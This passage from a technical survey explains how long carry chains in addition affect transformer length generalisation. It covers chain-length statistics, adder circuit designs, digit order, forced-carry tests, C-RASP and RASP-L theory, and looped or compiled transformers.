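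With random bits, half of all columns propagate an incoming carry. The column that determines whether a carry arrives is therefore the next one down half the time, two down a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average distance of about two columns.

### How long the chains are in random sums

A chain of at least *k* columns starts with a generate column, which has probability 1/4, followed by *k* − 1 propagate columns, each with probability 1/2. If at least *k* − 1 columns lie above a given column, such a chain starts there with probability 1/2^(*k*+1).

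Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946), in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, used this to estimate how long a computer would need for its carries. Let *p*ₙ(*k*) be the probability that a random *n*-bit sum contains a chain of *k* or more columns. Adding a column at the top creates the first such chain only if the top *k* columns form one and the *n* − *k* columns below contain none. This gives

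*p*ₙ(*k*) = *p*ₙ₋₁(*k*) + (1 − *p*ₙ₋ₖ(*k*)) / 2^(*k*+1).

Each added column raises the probability by at most 1/2^(*k*+1), so *p*ₙ(*k*) is at most (*n* − *k* + 1)/2^(*k*+1). The average length of the longest chain is the sum of *p*ₙ(*k*) over all *k*. They proved that this average is at most log₂ *n* by bounding each term by the smaller of this fraction and 1. For their 40-bit machine, the exact average was 4.62 columns, and the worst case was 39 carries in a row.

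*Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) gives a modern proof of a more precise result. Two chains of *k* columns can't overlap, because the generate column of one would have to be a propagate column of the other. Chains in separate places are independent. The number of such chains therefore approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*/2^(*k*+1), and the probability of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*n*/2^(*k*+1)). The average length of the longest chain is then about log₂ *n* − 0.67.

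Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, reach nearly the same bound without calculating the probability of a chain. In a propagate column, the two operands have opposite digits, so the second operand and the position of a long chain determine that stretch of the first operand. Stating the position takes about log₂ *n* bits. A chain much longer than that would therefore give a shorter description of the first operand, and few random strings have one.

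The following table applies these results to operands of equal length.

| Bits per operand | Average longest chain | Sums with a chain of 10 or more columns | Sums with a chain of 20 or more, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| 500 | 8.3 | 21% | 23 |
| 2,000 | 10.3 | 62% | 94 |

The 50-bit figure in the last column is easy to check. A chain of 20 columns can start in 31 places, each with probability 1/2²¹, and 31/2²¹ is about 1.5 in 100,000. A test set of 2,000 random 50-bit sums therefore has only about a 3% chance of containing such a chain. Using longer sums helps little, because doubling the length adds only one column to the average longest chain.

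Long carry chains are even rarer in decimal than in binary. About one in 54 million random 50-digit decimal sums contains a chain of ten or more columns.

### Looking back only a few columns

These numbers make a shortcut possible. Suppose a model checks only the *w* columns below the one it is working on, and assumes there is no carry if all of them propagate. It makes a mistake only when a chain has more than *w* columns. The table shows how it would do on random 50-bit sums, counting the final carry as a digit of the answer.

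| Columns checked | Digits right | Sums fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 19% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 69% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 99.999% | 99.97% |

A model that checks only the previous ten columns for a carry would seem to have learned to add at 50 bits, where its exact-match accuracy would be 99%. Its accuracy would then fall to 89% at 500 bits and 61% at 2,000 bits. A researcher might attribute this decline to positional encoding, although the model would be following the same rule at every length. Accuracy would fall because longer sums are more likely to contain a carry chain too long for that rule.

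A model that checks for carries only in the three columns to the right of each digit fails on 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000 (127 + 1 = 128). In this sum, the ones column generates a carry, the next six columns propagate it and the top column kills it. The model gets the lowest four digits right because the ones column is within its range. For each higher digit, it checks three propagate columns and treats the incoming carry as 0, so it writes 01110000 (112), with half of the digits wrong. A model that checks more columns still fails when the row of 1s is long enough.

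In binary, 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000. Changing the second operand to 00000000 makes the answer 01111111, so changing the last bit of one operand changes all eight digits of the answer. A method that ignores the ones column when it writes the top digit will get at least one of these sums wrong.

Trained models do take shortcuts of this kind. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested pretrained language models on three-digit decimal sums. The models usually got the first digit of the answer right when the tens digits alone determined whether 1 carried into the hundreds, and often got it wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, as in 147 + 255. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look ahead one column and guess when that column's digits don't determine the carry.

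They calculate that this heuristic would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma-7B. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 comes from 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the heuristic should get only about 95% right. That is close to the 94.6% for Mistral-7B and suggests that Gemma-7B did slightly better than the heuristic. The errors on sums chosen to have a 9 in the tens column are stronger evidence than the match in overall accuracy.

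Models can do far worse on long-chain sums than on ordinary ones, as Kim and No (2026) show in *The Confidence Shortcut*. They trained small masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order, on 20,000 decimal sums with 32-digit operands. Their chain lengths count only propagate columns and include runs that no carry passes through. One model, trained with extra weight on digits it already found easy, got 99.9% of ordinary sums fully right but 2.6% of sums with a chain of at least 28 columns. Both tests used sums of the same length, so new digit positions can't explain the drop.

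In 751 cases, another of their models wrote the digit just above a chain before any digit inside it. Each time, it used the carry out of that column instead of the carry into it. This carry value was right in 441 cases and wrong in the other 310.

### Chains in sums of uneven length

When the operands are unpadded and differ in length, a carry chain can start only where they overlap, because a generate column needs a 1 from each operand. Above the overlap, a 1 in the longer operand makes a propagate column and a 0 makes a kill column, so a carry that leaves the overlap stops at the first 0.

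A random digit is 1 half the time, so each column above the overlap is as likely to pass on a carry as a column inside it. Only the number of starting places changes. Compare two ways of dividing 48 random digits:

- Two 24-digit operands have 24 columns in which a chain can start, and the longest chain averages 3.9 columns.
- A 36-digit and a 12-digit operand have 12 such columns, and the longest chain averages 3.1 columns.

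Very long chains are nevertheless more common in the uneven sum, because it has more columns above those where a chain can start. A chain of 20 columns can start in any of the 12 overlapping columns, and its probability is about 5.7 in a million. When both operands have 24 digits, it can start in only five columns, and the probability falls to about 2.4 in a million. Both are too low for a model to learn much from such cases.

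A carry can travel beyond the overlap, the columns where both operands have digits. In 111111 + 1 = 1000000, the operands overlap in one column, but the carry chain spans six. A model that added the overlapping digits correctly but copied the rest of the longer operand unchanged would give 111110. A test of unpadded addition therefore needs sums in which a carry leaves the overlap and meets a long row of 1s, and random splits almost never produce them.

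### Ripple-carry and carry-lookahead

Carry chains have long been a problem for designers of adding circuits too. In a ripple-carry adder, as in the school method, each column needs the carry from the column to its right, so a sum of *n* columns can take *n* steps. The hardware is simple, but the machine must allow enough time for the slowest case unless it can detect that the carries have finished.

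A carry-lookahead adder avoids the wait by working out what blocks of columns do to a carry. Like a single column, a block can generate, propagate or kill a carry. Two neighbouring blocks together do whatever the upper block does, unless it propagates, in which case they do whatever the lower block does. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* describes how a circuit combines blocks of doubling size to find every carry in a number of rounds proportional to log₂ *n*.

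In 01111111 + 00000001, the columns from left to right are K P P P P P P G, where K means kill, P propagate and G generate. Combining neighbouring columns gives K P P G for the four pairs, and combining neighbouring pairs gives K G for the two halves. The right half therefore generates a carry, which reaches the leftmost column because the next three columns all propagate. A ripple-carry adder would pass the carry through seven columns one at a time. For 64 columns, six rounds of combining, with the block size doubling each round, replace up to 64 steps.

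Beigel and colleagues analyse a third design that exploits the rarity of long chains. In each round, it adds all the columns without carrying, then moves the resulting carries up one column and treats them as a new number to add. It stops when no carries remain. On random inputs it needs about log₂ *n* rounds, roughly half as many as they count for carry-lookahead, but in the worst case it needs *n*. Long chains slow this adder down, but unlike the look-back shortcut, it still gives the right answer.

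*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a neural network with 99 trainable parameters that adds by repeatedly applying one local rule. After training on 16-bit sums, it added correctly at every length tested, both for random operands and for a row of 1s plus 1. For the latter, the number of steps grew in proportion to the length, as in a ripple-carry adder.

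A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't ripple a carry through arbitrarily many columns before writing a digit. It could combine blocks of columns, as a carry-lookahead circuit does, up to a size limited by its depth. It could also attend directly to the column that decides the carry, if it can find that column at any distance in one pass. It can also spread the ripple over the tokens of its answer, but only if it writes the least significant digit first.

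### Why digit order matters

A model that writes the least significant digit first can recover each carry from the previous column. Let *a* and *b* be the operand digits of that column and *s* its sum digit. The carry out is *a* if *a* = *b*, and 1 − *s* otherwise. Equivalently, the carry out is 1 when at least two of *a*, *b* and 1 − *s* are 1.

In 01111111 + 00000001, the ones column holds two 1s, so its sum digit is 0 and it sends out a carry. The twos column holds 1 and 0 and receives the carry, so its sum digit is also 0. The model can infer from that 0 that a carry goes on to the fours column. The same step repeats up to the top column, where the carry becomes a 1. The chain covers seven columns, but the model never has to look back more than one column. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that, when the sum is written from the ones column up, each digit is a function of two operand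 digits and one carry.

When the most significant digit is written first, the model has to work out the carry into the top column before it writes anything. For a row of 1s, this means checking every column down to the ones. Some later digits are easier, because each written digit shows whether a carry entered its column, and so whether the next column down sent one out. If that next column propagates, it received a carry exactly when it sent one out, so the model doesn't have to check the columns below it. If it generates or kills, it sends out the same carry whatever it receives, so the model has to check the lower columns again. With random bits, this happens in half of all columns.

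In Lee and colleagues' experiments on small decimal sums, models that wrote the highest digit first levelled off at slightly over 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 training examples. Models that wrote the answer in reverse, lowest digit first, needed far fewer examples to do well.

Kim and No could test the effect of digit order without retraining, because their models can fill in an answer's digits in any order. Normally such a model first writes the digit it predicts with the highest confidence. One model trained to match this procedure correctly answered 90.8% of sums with chains of at least 28 columns. When made to write the least significant digit first, the same model answered all of them correctly. LLaDA-8B, a large pretrained diffusion model, improved from 91.5% to 100% on 200 sums with a chain of 28. But the model that scored 2.6% on the longest chains rose only to 3.0%, presumably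 because it had never learned a reliable rule for a single column.

Writing the lowest digit first lets a model use a local rule, but the model may still learn the highest digits first, as Zhao and colleagues found.

### Tests with forced carries

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced index hints in 2023, compared the two orders on long carries. They trained six-layer decoders with learned absolute encodings on zero-padded decimal sums, drawing the two operand lengths independently, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. Without hints, the models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. They tested the models with hints on easy 50-digit sums with random digits and on hard ones with the longest possible carry chain, as in the three-digit example 381 + 619 = 1000.

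| Output order, with index hints | Random 50-digit sums | 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain |
|---|---|---|
| highest digit first | strong length generalisation | none |
| lowest digit first | strong length generalisation | most runs perfect after training on more than 40 digits |

The two orders looked equally good on random sums. The hints had solved alignment for both, so the failure in the top row comes from the carries.

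Zhou and colleagues then drew the length of each training sum's carry chain uniformly between 0 and the length of the sum, and built the sum around that chain. With this balanced sampling, models that wrote the highest digit first also generalised strongly to the hard 50-digit sums. The task was therefore possible with that digit order, but random training sums had rarely required the models to look further than a few columns.

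*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a milder effect of digit order. Its models started with decimal sums of up to 10 digits and then trained on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. On sums with a carry through 20 columns, models with reversed answers stayed close to 100% accuracy, and models with answers in the usual order still got 80% right. The training data contained very few long chains, so looking back a fixed few columns can't explain the 80%.

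The Neural GPU shows that balanced training doesn't always help. Kaiser and Sutskever's model scored perfectly on random 2,000-bit sums, but this is little evidence of how it handles long carries, because only about one such sum in 2,100 has a chain of more than 20 columns. Because the networks failed on longer chains, Price and colleagues added sums with long carries to the training data, which had operands of up to 20 digits. The networks then usually handled carries through 20 columns, but still not through 30. The Neural GPU makes enough updates for a carry to cross the whole sum, so a lack of computing steps can't be the reason.

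Zhou and colleagues' success is hard to compare directly with this failure because the networks differed and so did the amount of extrapolation. The forced carries in Price and colleagues' test were 50% longer than the longest in training, while a model trained on 40 digits and tested on 50 has to handle numbers only 25% longer.

Random starting weights also made a large difference. Price and colleagues trained a decimal version with 1,121 seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before a network got more than half of the sums wrong. For 94% of the networks, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. For about 5% it was at least 33, for 1% at least 52, and for the best network 112. If the trend continued, finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take roughly 200 million attempts.

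The longest possible carry chain is an obvious test, but its answers barely vary. In binary, a chain that covers all *n* columns always produces a 1 followed by *n* zeros, and in decimal only the last digit of the answer can vary. A model that had learned to recognise this pattern could pass without following the carry.

Results from language models that write out their working suggest this concern is real. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model correctly answered 96.8% to 100% of sums with a carry through every column, and only 65.6% to 73.8% of sums whose digits looked as though they would produce a long chain but did not. A better test would mix chains of every length and position, and pair each sum with a nearly identical one in which the deciding column stops the carry.

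## What theory predicts about addition

Experiments can show that transformers fail to line up digits or follow carries, but not whether a better-trained model would succeed. Since 2023, researchers have tried to predict from the transformer's design which tasks it will length-generalise on. The most developed of these theories predicts that transformers will fail to length-generalise on addition in its usual written form.

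### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror the steps of a transformer. A program turns one sequence into another of the same length. It can change each element separately, or combine elements from several positions in a simplified attention step. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced index hints in 2023, considered RASP too powerful to predict what models learn, so they defined a restricted version called RASP-L. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. They set this limit because position vectors trained to support such arithmetic over 20 tokens may not support it over 50.

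According to their conjecture, a decoder trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to length-generalise on a task under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data is diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails elsewhere.

The last condition helps explain why training on sums with long carry chains worked, because such sums rule out programs that look back only a few columns.

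Ordinary addition doesn't meet the second condition. The school method requires arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the prompt, to locate the operand digits for each column. When the most significant digit comes first, carries also have to move in the opposite direction to the one in which a decoder reads. Index hints remove the need for arithmetic on positions, which let Zhou and colleagues write RASP-L programs for both digit orders. The program for least-significant-first answers is much shorter, and models also learned that order faster.

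Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict results, and don't claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. The conjecture's weak point is that they judge a task to be hard because they could not write a short program for it. As Huang and colleagues point out, RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so it is unclear how to prove that no such program exists.

### A precise version

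To turn the conjecture into a theorem, Huang and colleagues replaced training with an idealised learner. The learner is given the correct output for every input up to length *n*/2. It then picks one of the simplest transformers that have room for *n* tokens and reproduce all these outputs exactly. Simplicity here depends on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights.

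The measure of simplicity also penalises attention that depends only on position, summed over all distances. Without this penalty, a model that fits short inputs could attend arbitrarily at distances that never occur in those inputs.

The theorem identifies the tasks on which this learner is guaranteed to length-generalise while the complexity of its models stays bounded. They are exactly the tasks that one idealised model, called a Limit Transformer, can solve at every length while using positions in only two ways:

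- Periodic information gives the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, for instance whether the position is odd or even.
- Local information lets the model pick out a token a set number of places back, such as the previous one, up to a fixed maximum distance.

The model can also find tokens by content or average over all of them. But it can't pick out the token *n* + 1 places back for every *n*, which padded sums require.

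### C-RASP

The easiest way to show that a task belongs to this class is to write a program for it in C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. Huang and colleagues added periodic and local information to it. A C-RASP program works with statements that are true or false at each position and with counts, which it can add, subtract and compare. Information moves between positions only through counting, such as counting how many positions so far hold a 1.

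The following program checks whether a binary string contains a 1 directly followed by a 0. It is one of Huang and colleagues' examples, with digits in place of their letters. At each position *i*, it computes five things:

1. *A*(*i*) is the number of 1s at position *i* − 1, which is 0 or 1.
2. *B*(*i*) is true if *A*(*i*) ≥ 1.
3. *D*(*i*) is true if position *i* holds a 0 and *B*(*i*) is true.
4. *E*(*i*) is the number of positions up to *i* at which *D* is true.
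5. *F*(*i*) is true if *E*(*i*) ≥ 1.

The table shows the program running on 01101.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| *D* | no | no | no | yes | no |
| *E* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *F* | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The value of *F* at the last position is the answer, here yes. The same five lines work for a string of any length.

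Counting suits transformers because a head that spreads its attention evenly computes the share of positions that meet a condition, and comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing the two counts. Huang and colleagues proved that every C-RASP program with periodic and local information has a matching Limit Transformer, so the idealised learner length-generalises on any task that such a program solves.

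They also tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that no program exists for the other four. Trained transformers length-generalised only on the 13 languages with programs.

### Adding zero is copying

Huang and colleagues' proof that addition is outside the class has three premises:

1. When a Limit Transformer of this kind reads 2*N* tokens, at most about *C* log *N* bits of information pass from the first half to the second. The number *C* depends on the model but not on *N*.
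2. Copying an arbitrary string of *N* bits requires *N* bits to pass.
3. Adding zero to a number is copying it.

The first premise follows from limited precision. The model rounds its attention scores, so the tokens in the first half fall into a fixed number of groups, and a later token gives every member of a group the same score. Tokens close to the boundary get their own groups because local information can distinguish them. The model can compute the second half from just the size of each group and the sum of its value vectors. Each size and each sum takes a number of bits proportional to log *N*, and the number of groups, heads and layers doesn't grow with *N*.

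Copying needs *N* bits to cross the middle of the input. When the first half is a string and the second half is a proposed copy, a model that copies correctly predicts every token of the second half only if the two strings match. If two different strings produced the same message across the middle, the model would predict the same copy for both. The 2^*N* possible strings therefore need at least 2^*N* different messages, which takes *N* bits. For large enough *N*, this is more than *C* log *N*.

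An example such as 110101 + 0 = 110101 shows why the third premise holds. A model that can add any two numbers can add zero to any number, so it can copy any binary string. The class contains no Limit Transformer that can copy binary strings of every length, so it contains none that can add numbers of every length.

For any fixed second operand, not just zero, different first operands give different sums, so the answer always contains *N* bits of information about the first operand.

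The argument holds with or without padding. In 110101 + 000000 = 0110101, the extra zeros contain no information about the first operand, and all of that operand's digits still come before the middle of the text. Reversing the digits doesn't help, because a reversed copy contains the same *N* bits. Interleaving the operands doesn't help either, because all their digits still come before the answer. Padding can make short sums easier to learn, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to make ordinary transformers length-generalise.

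The argument doesn't apply if each sum digit comes directly after its two operand digits, starting from the lowest column. Information about at most one column and a carry then has to pass any point in the text. The previous five tokens determine each sum digit, so a C-RASP program can compute the sum from periodic and local information. The theory therefore predicts length generalisation for this format.

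### Carries as a formal language

Suppose the digits are already lined up and the model receives one token per column, starting from the lowest. Each token marks whether its column generates, propagates or kills a carry. A carry leaves the last column exactly when the last token other than "propagate" is "generate". For example, the sequence kill, generate, propagate, propagate ends with a carry, but generate, kill, propagate, propagate does not.

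Huang and colleagues proved in Lemma 11 that C-RASP can't recognise a language with the same structure. The language, Σ\*be\*, consists of the strings of *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last letter other than *e* is *b*. If *a* stands for kill, *b* for generate and *e* for propagate, these are exactly the column sequences that end with a carry. They present the language as a simple model of a memory task and don't mention carries, so the connection to addition is an inference from their lemma.

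In their proof, Huang and colleagues build on a 2008 result by Krebs to show that no C-RASP program can detect two generate columns with only propagate columns between them. If a C-RASP program could compute the carry after each column, a few more lines would let it detect this pattern by counting the generate columns that receive a carry. So no C-RASP program can compute these carries.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) found the same kind of limit in retrieval. The models read a sequence followed by a query symbol, and have to return the token next to an earlier occurrence of that symbol. C-RASP can express this task for the first occurrence but not the last.

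This difference matters for digit order. If the columns run from the highest to the lowest, the final carry depends on the first column that doesn't propagate a carry, which a program can find by counting. But the carry into any other column depends on the first non-propagating column below it, so the search starts at a different place for each column, and Lemma 11 doesn't show whether a program can do all of these searches.

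Alignment alone is therefore not enough for a C-RASP program that has to compute carries in a single pass from the lowest column up. A decoder that writes the lowest digit first avoids the problem, because it can work out the carry from the sum digit it has just written. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models with index hints needed specially balanced training data for long carry chains only if they wrote the highest digit first.

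The copying argument rules out every Limit Transformer in the class. Lemma 11, the result about carries, is weaker because it rules out only C-RASP programs, and it is unknown whether every such Limit Transformer has a C-RASP equivalent. Counting bits can't settle this, because a carry is a single bit.

### How far the theory applies

Huang and colleagues' theorem covers learned absolute encodings and models without positional encoding. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, cite a 2025 result by Yang and colleagues that places transformers with rotary encodings within C-RASP too. They expect the same failures with rotary encodings and with ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

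The theorem doesn't cover Abacus embeddings or position coupling, because they assign positions by column rather than by token. Their success with long sums therefore doesn't contradict the theory.

Unlike a model in real training, the idealised learner sees every short input and fits them all exactly. This assumption is least realistic for addition. Huang and colleagues' large models often made mistakes even on sums of the lengths they were trained on, so their failure on longer sums is not a clean test of the theorem.

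The theorem also doesn't give the length at which a model will fail. If *C* were 10, the copying argument would apply from *N* = 59, and if *C* were 100, from about *N* = 1,000. In a real model, *C* could be far larger, because the number of groups can grow very quickly with the size of the vectors. The theory doesn't predict the specific failures that Huang and colleagues observed on sums of 101 to 150 tokens, though they are consistent with it.

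The theory also does not rule out success at twice the training length. For tasks outside the class, Huang and colleagues prove only that the learner keeps failing under some schedule in which test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths.

Tests of copying in large pretrained models support the idea that repeated tokens cause copying errors, though only in long texts. Veitsman and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even with repeated characters. In nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens, the models made some mistakes, and most began at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph. To choose the right successor, the model has to keep track of its place, and nearly every digit in a long binary number has more than one possible successor.

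### Circuits that can add

Theories based on circuits predict that addition is easy. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Each gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the circuit's input. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold.

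Addition is in AC⁰ because a circuit can check every possible origin of a carry at once. Let *g*ⱼ mean that column *j* generates and *p*ⱼ that it propagates. The carry into column *k* is

*c*ₖ = OR over all *j* < *k* of (*g*ⱼ AND *p*ⱼ₊₁ AND … AND *p*ₖ₋₁).

For 50-bit operands, this takes 1,275 AND gates and 50 OR gates. A 500-bit adder needs many more gates but no more layers.

This doesn't contradict the copying argument, because each input length has its own circuit. The designer connects the right operand digits to each sum digit, so the circuit doesn't have to work out the alignment, and a 51-bit adder can be wired entirely differently from a 50-bit one. A transformer has to use the same weights at both lengths.

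Under standard assumptions about precision, TC⁰ is also only an upper limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Transformers can't necessarily compute everything in TC⁰. C-RASP covers only part of TC⁰. For example, parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, is in TC⁰ but not in C-RASP.

### Seven theories compared

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the results of trained models. They counted a task as easy for length generalisation if at least one model met their 90% standard at every tested size up to 256. The table shows what each theory predicts for addition and how many length-generalisation results it matched across all the tasks it applies to.

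| Theory | What it models | Addition | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | attention that picks a single earlier token | hard | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | fixed-depth circuits | easy | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates | easy | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | counting over earlier tokens | hard | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | many computers exchanging limited messages | easy | 8 of 16 |
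| BAPO | limited information passing from earlier to later tokens | hard | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | how often changing one bit changes the answer | easy | 5 of 6 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all 16 tasks, but a rule that called every task hard would have been right on 10 of them, because 10 were hard for the trained models. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two tasks with nested brackets of limited depth, and failure on a task called 1-hop induction.

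The error on 1-hop induction matters for carries because both the task and finding a carry require retrieving a last occurrence. In 1-hop induction, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the token after it. Models with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and positional encoding length-generalised on this task.

However, the test sequences used only four symbols and never repeated one immediately, so the last occurrence was usually close. Looking back ten tokens would find it about 97% of the time. As with random sums, a model may score highly by looking back only a short way, without having learned a method that works at any distance.

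Altabaa and colleagues apply the theories to the task of checking whether a proposed sum is correct, but the trained models had to write the sum. This difference matters for sensitivity, which here is the average number of single-bit changes that affect the verdict. Almost every random proposal is wrong and stays wrong when one bit changes, so the average for *n*-bit operands is only (3*n* + 1)/2ⁿ, or about 0.1 for 8-bit operands. This makes checking look easy but is weak evidence about how hard it is to write a sum. The paper is also inconsistent about sensitivity, since its table marks addition as easy by that measure, while its text counts sensitivity among the theories that predict failure.

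A theory can also correctly predict failure for the wrong reason. Altabaa and colleagues argue that models fail at addition at least partly because it is hard to learn, since accuracy on sums of a fixed size rose with more training data and varied between random seeds.

That is good evidence about sums of a fixed size, but C-RASP makes no prediction about those, because the C-RASP argument against addition concerns a single method for all lengths. Both explanations can be right. Slow learning could limit accuracy at the training lengths, and the lack of a general method could limit it at longer ones. The two may be connected, since Zhou and colleagues found that models also tend to learn tasks faster when the tasks have simpler RASP-L programs.

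### Later theory

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how long the training inputs need to be. Chen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for an ideal learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. For this learner to learn a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, all inputs up to length 2*c* − 2 are enough, where *c* is the number of states. An automaton that reads columns from the lowest up needs only two states, carry and no carry, so the ideal learner could learn the carry rule from sequences of at most two columns. The rule is very simple, but it is hard in C-RASP because a program has to express it through counting.

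For C-RASP programs with two layers, the bound is much larger, growing as the precision raised to a power proportional to the number of heads. So even a task in C-RASP might need impractically long training inputs. The bounds don't apply to ordinary addition, which is outside C-RASP.

Kraus and colleagues identify copying with repeated symbols and retrieving a last occurrence as the two main obstacles to length generalisation when models write out long computations. Addition presents both. To avoid the first, they give each memory location its own label, called a signpost token, which appears wherever the text refers to that location. They say that signposts generalise index hints and that their theory justifies why the hints help.

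The justification requires the number of labels to grow with the problem. C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, so Kraus and colleagues use an extension, C\*-RASP, which allows unlimited symbols and can check whether two labels match. For addition, this means longer numbers need more index hints, and a fixed list of hints covers only a limited number of columns.

Without this extension, C-RASP underestimates how well transformers can use labels. Altabaa and colleagues proved that looking up an item by an *m*-bit label requires a C-RASP program whose size grows at least in proportion to 2^*m*/*m*. A single ordinary attention head can do the same lookup with vectors whose size grows only in proportion to *m*.

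## Repeated computation and written working

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a carry may have to cross any number of columns. If each layer moved a carry up by one column, a 12-layer model could move it about 12 columns. Merging blocks of columns, as in carry-lookahead, would raise the limit to 4,096 columns, but each layer would have to attend twice as far back as the one before. On long sums, these distances would be longer than any in training. The school method instead repeats one small step for each column.

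There are two ways to let a transformer take more steps on longer sums. One is to run the same layers repeatedly before the model answers, much as the Neural GPU repeatedly updated its grid. The other is to have the model write out its working, which pretrained models do in a freer form when they reason before answering.

### Tying the number of loops to the length

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) first show in theory that repetition is enough for binary addition. RASP-L has no loops, so they let a RASP-L program run a number of times that depends on the input's length. Their addition program runs *n* + 1 times for two *n*-digit operands. The table shows it adding 001 and 111 (1 + 7 = 8).

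| Steps done | Partial sum | Digits still to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 | 0111 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

Each step is one round of the adder that Beigel and colleagues analysed, which adds without carrying and then adds the carries as a new number. A decoder can't send information to the left, so the program leaves the carries where they are and shifts the partial sum one place to the right. After *n* + 1 steps, these shifts have also moved the sum to the place where the model writes its answer. With random digits, usually no carries are left after a few steps, and the remaining steps only move digits.

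Before the loop starts, the program aligns the operands by pairing their digits from the left, first with first, second with second and so on. This is correct only if the operands have equal lengths.

Fan and colleagues then trained a looped transformer without showing it this program. Its block has three layers and no positional encoding. At every loop, the model adds the original input vectors to the output of the previous loop, so each loop has direct access to the question. The model produces all the answer's digits together after the last loop, with the most significant digit first. A training sum with *n*-digit operands gets exactly *n* loops, and the loss depends only on the final output. Since the lengths run from 1 to 19, the same weights have to give correct answers at every loop count in that range. This is meant to favour a step that still works when repeated more often.

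The looped model's accuracy, averaged over five runs, was still almost perfect on sums ten digits longer than those in training. A 60-layer transformer that wrote its answer one token at a time failed at that length. Another model reused its layers but always looped 20 times. It generalised better than the 60-layer model but worse than the one with a varying number of loops.

At test time, the model needs a rule for when to stop looping. Fan and colleagues either ran it for the right number of loops or ran it longer and chose the loop where its confidence in its answer was highest. Both rules worked well for addition, because the answer tended to stay the same once it was right.

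### A program compiled into weights

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) show more directly, in *ALTA*, that repeated layers can add. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights without training. Their addition program uses decimal numbers, but its method doesn't depend on the base.

The program keeps three pointers, one to the current digit of each operand and one to the place for the next digit of the answer. The first layer sets the operand pointers to the ones digits, which it can find because they come just before the plus sign and the end mark. Each of the next *N* layers, where *N* is the number of digits in each operand, adds the two current digits and the carry, writes a digit of the answer and moves all three pointers one place to the left. A last layer writes the final carry. Adding two *N*-digit numbers therefore takes *N* + 2 layers,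 all with the same weights, and a halting rule ends the computation. The compiled model made no errors on a sample of sums with operands of 1 to 50 digits.

The pointers handle alignment. Each one moves only to the neighbouring position, and the model finds the current digits by the pointers that mark them. The distance from the answer to those digits still grows with the length of the numbers, but the model doesn't need that distance to find them. As printed, though, the program seems to need operands of equal width, because it stops when the first operand runs out and has no rule for a second operand that runs out earlier.

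Sums of up to three digits use every rule that the program needs. Shaw and colleagues showed this when they deleted every rule that such sums never trigger, and the program still worked at any length. Short examples therefore contain enough information to determine the whole procedure, but ordinary training may not find it.

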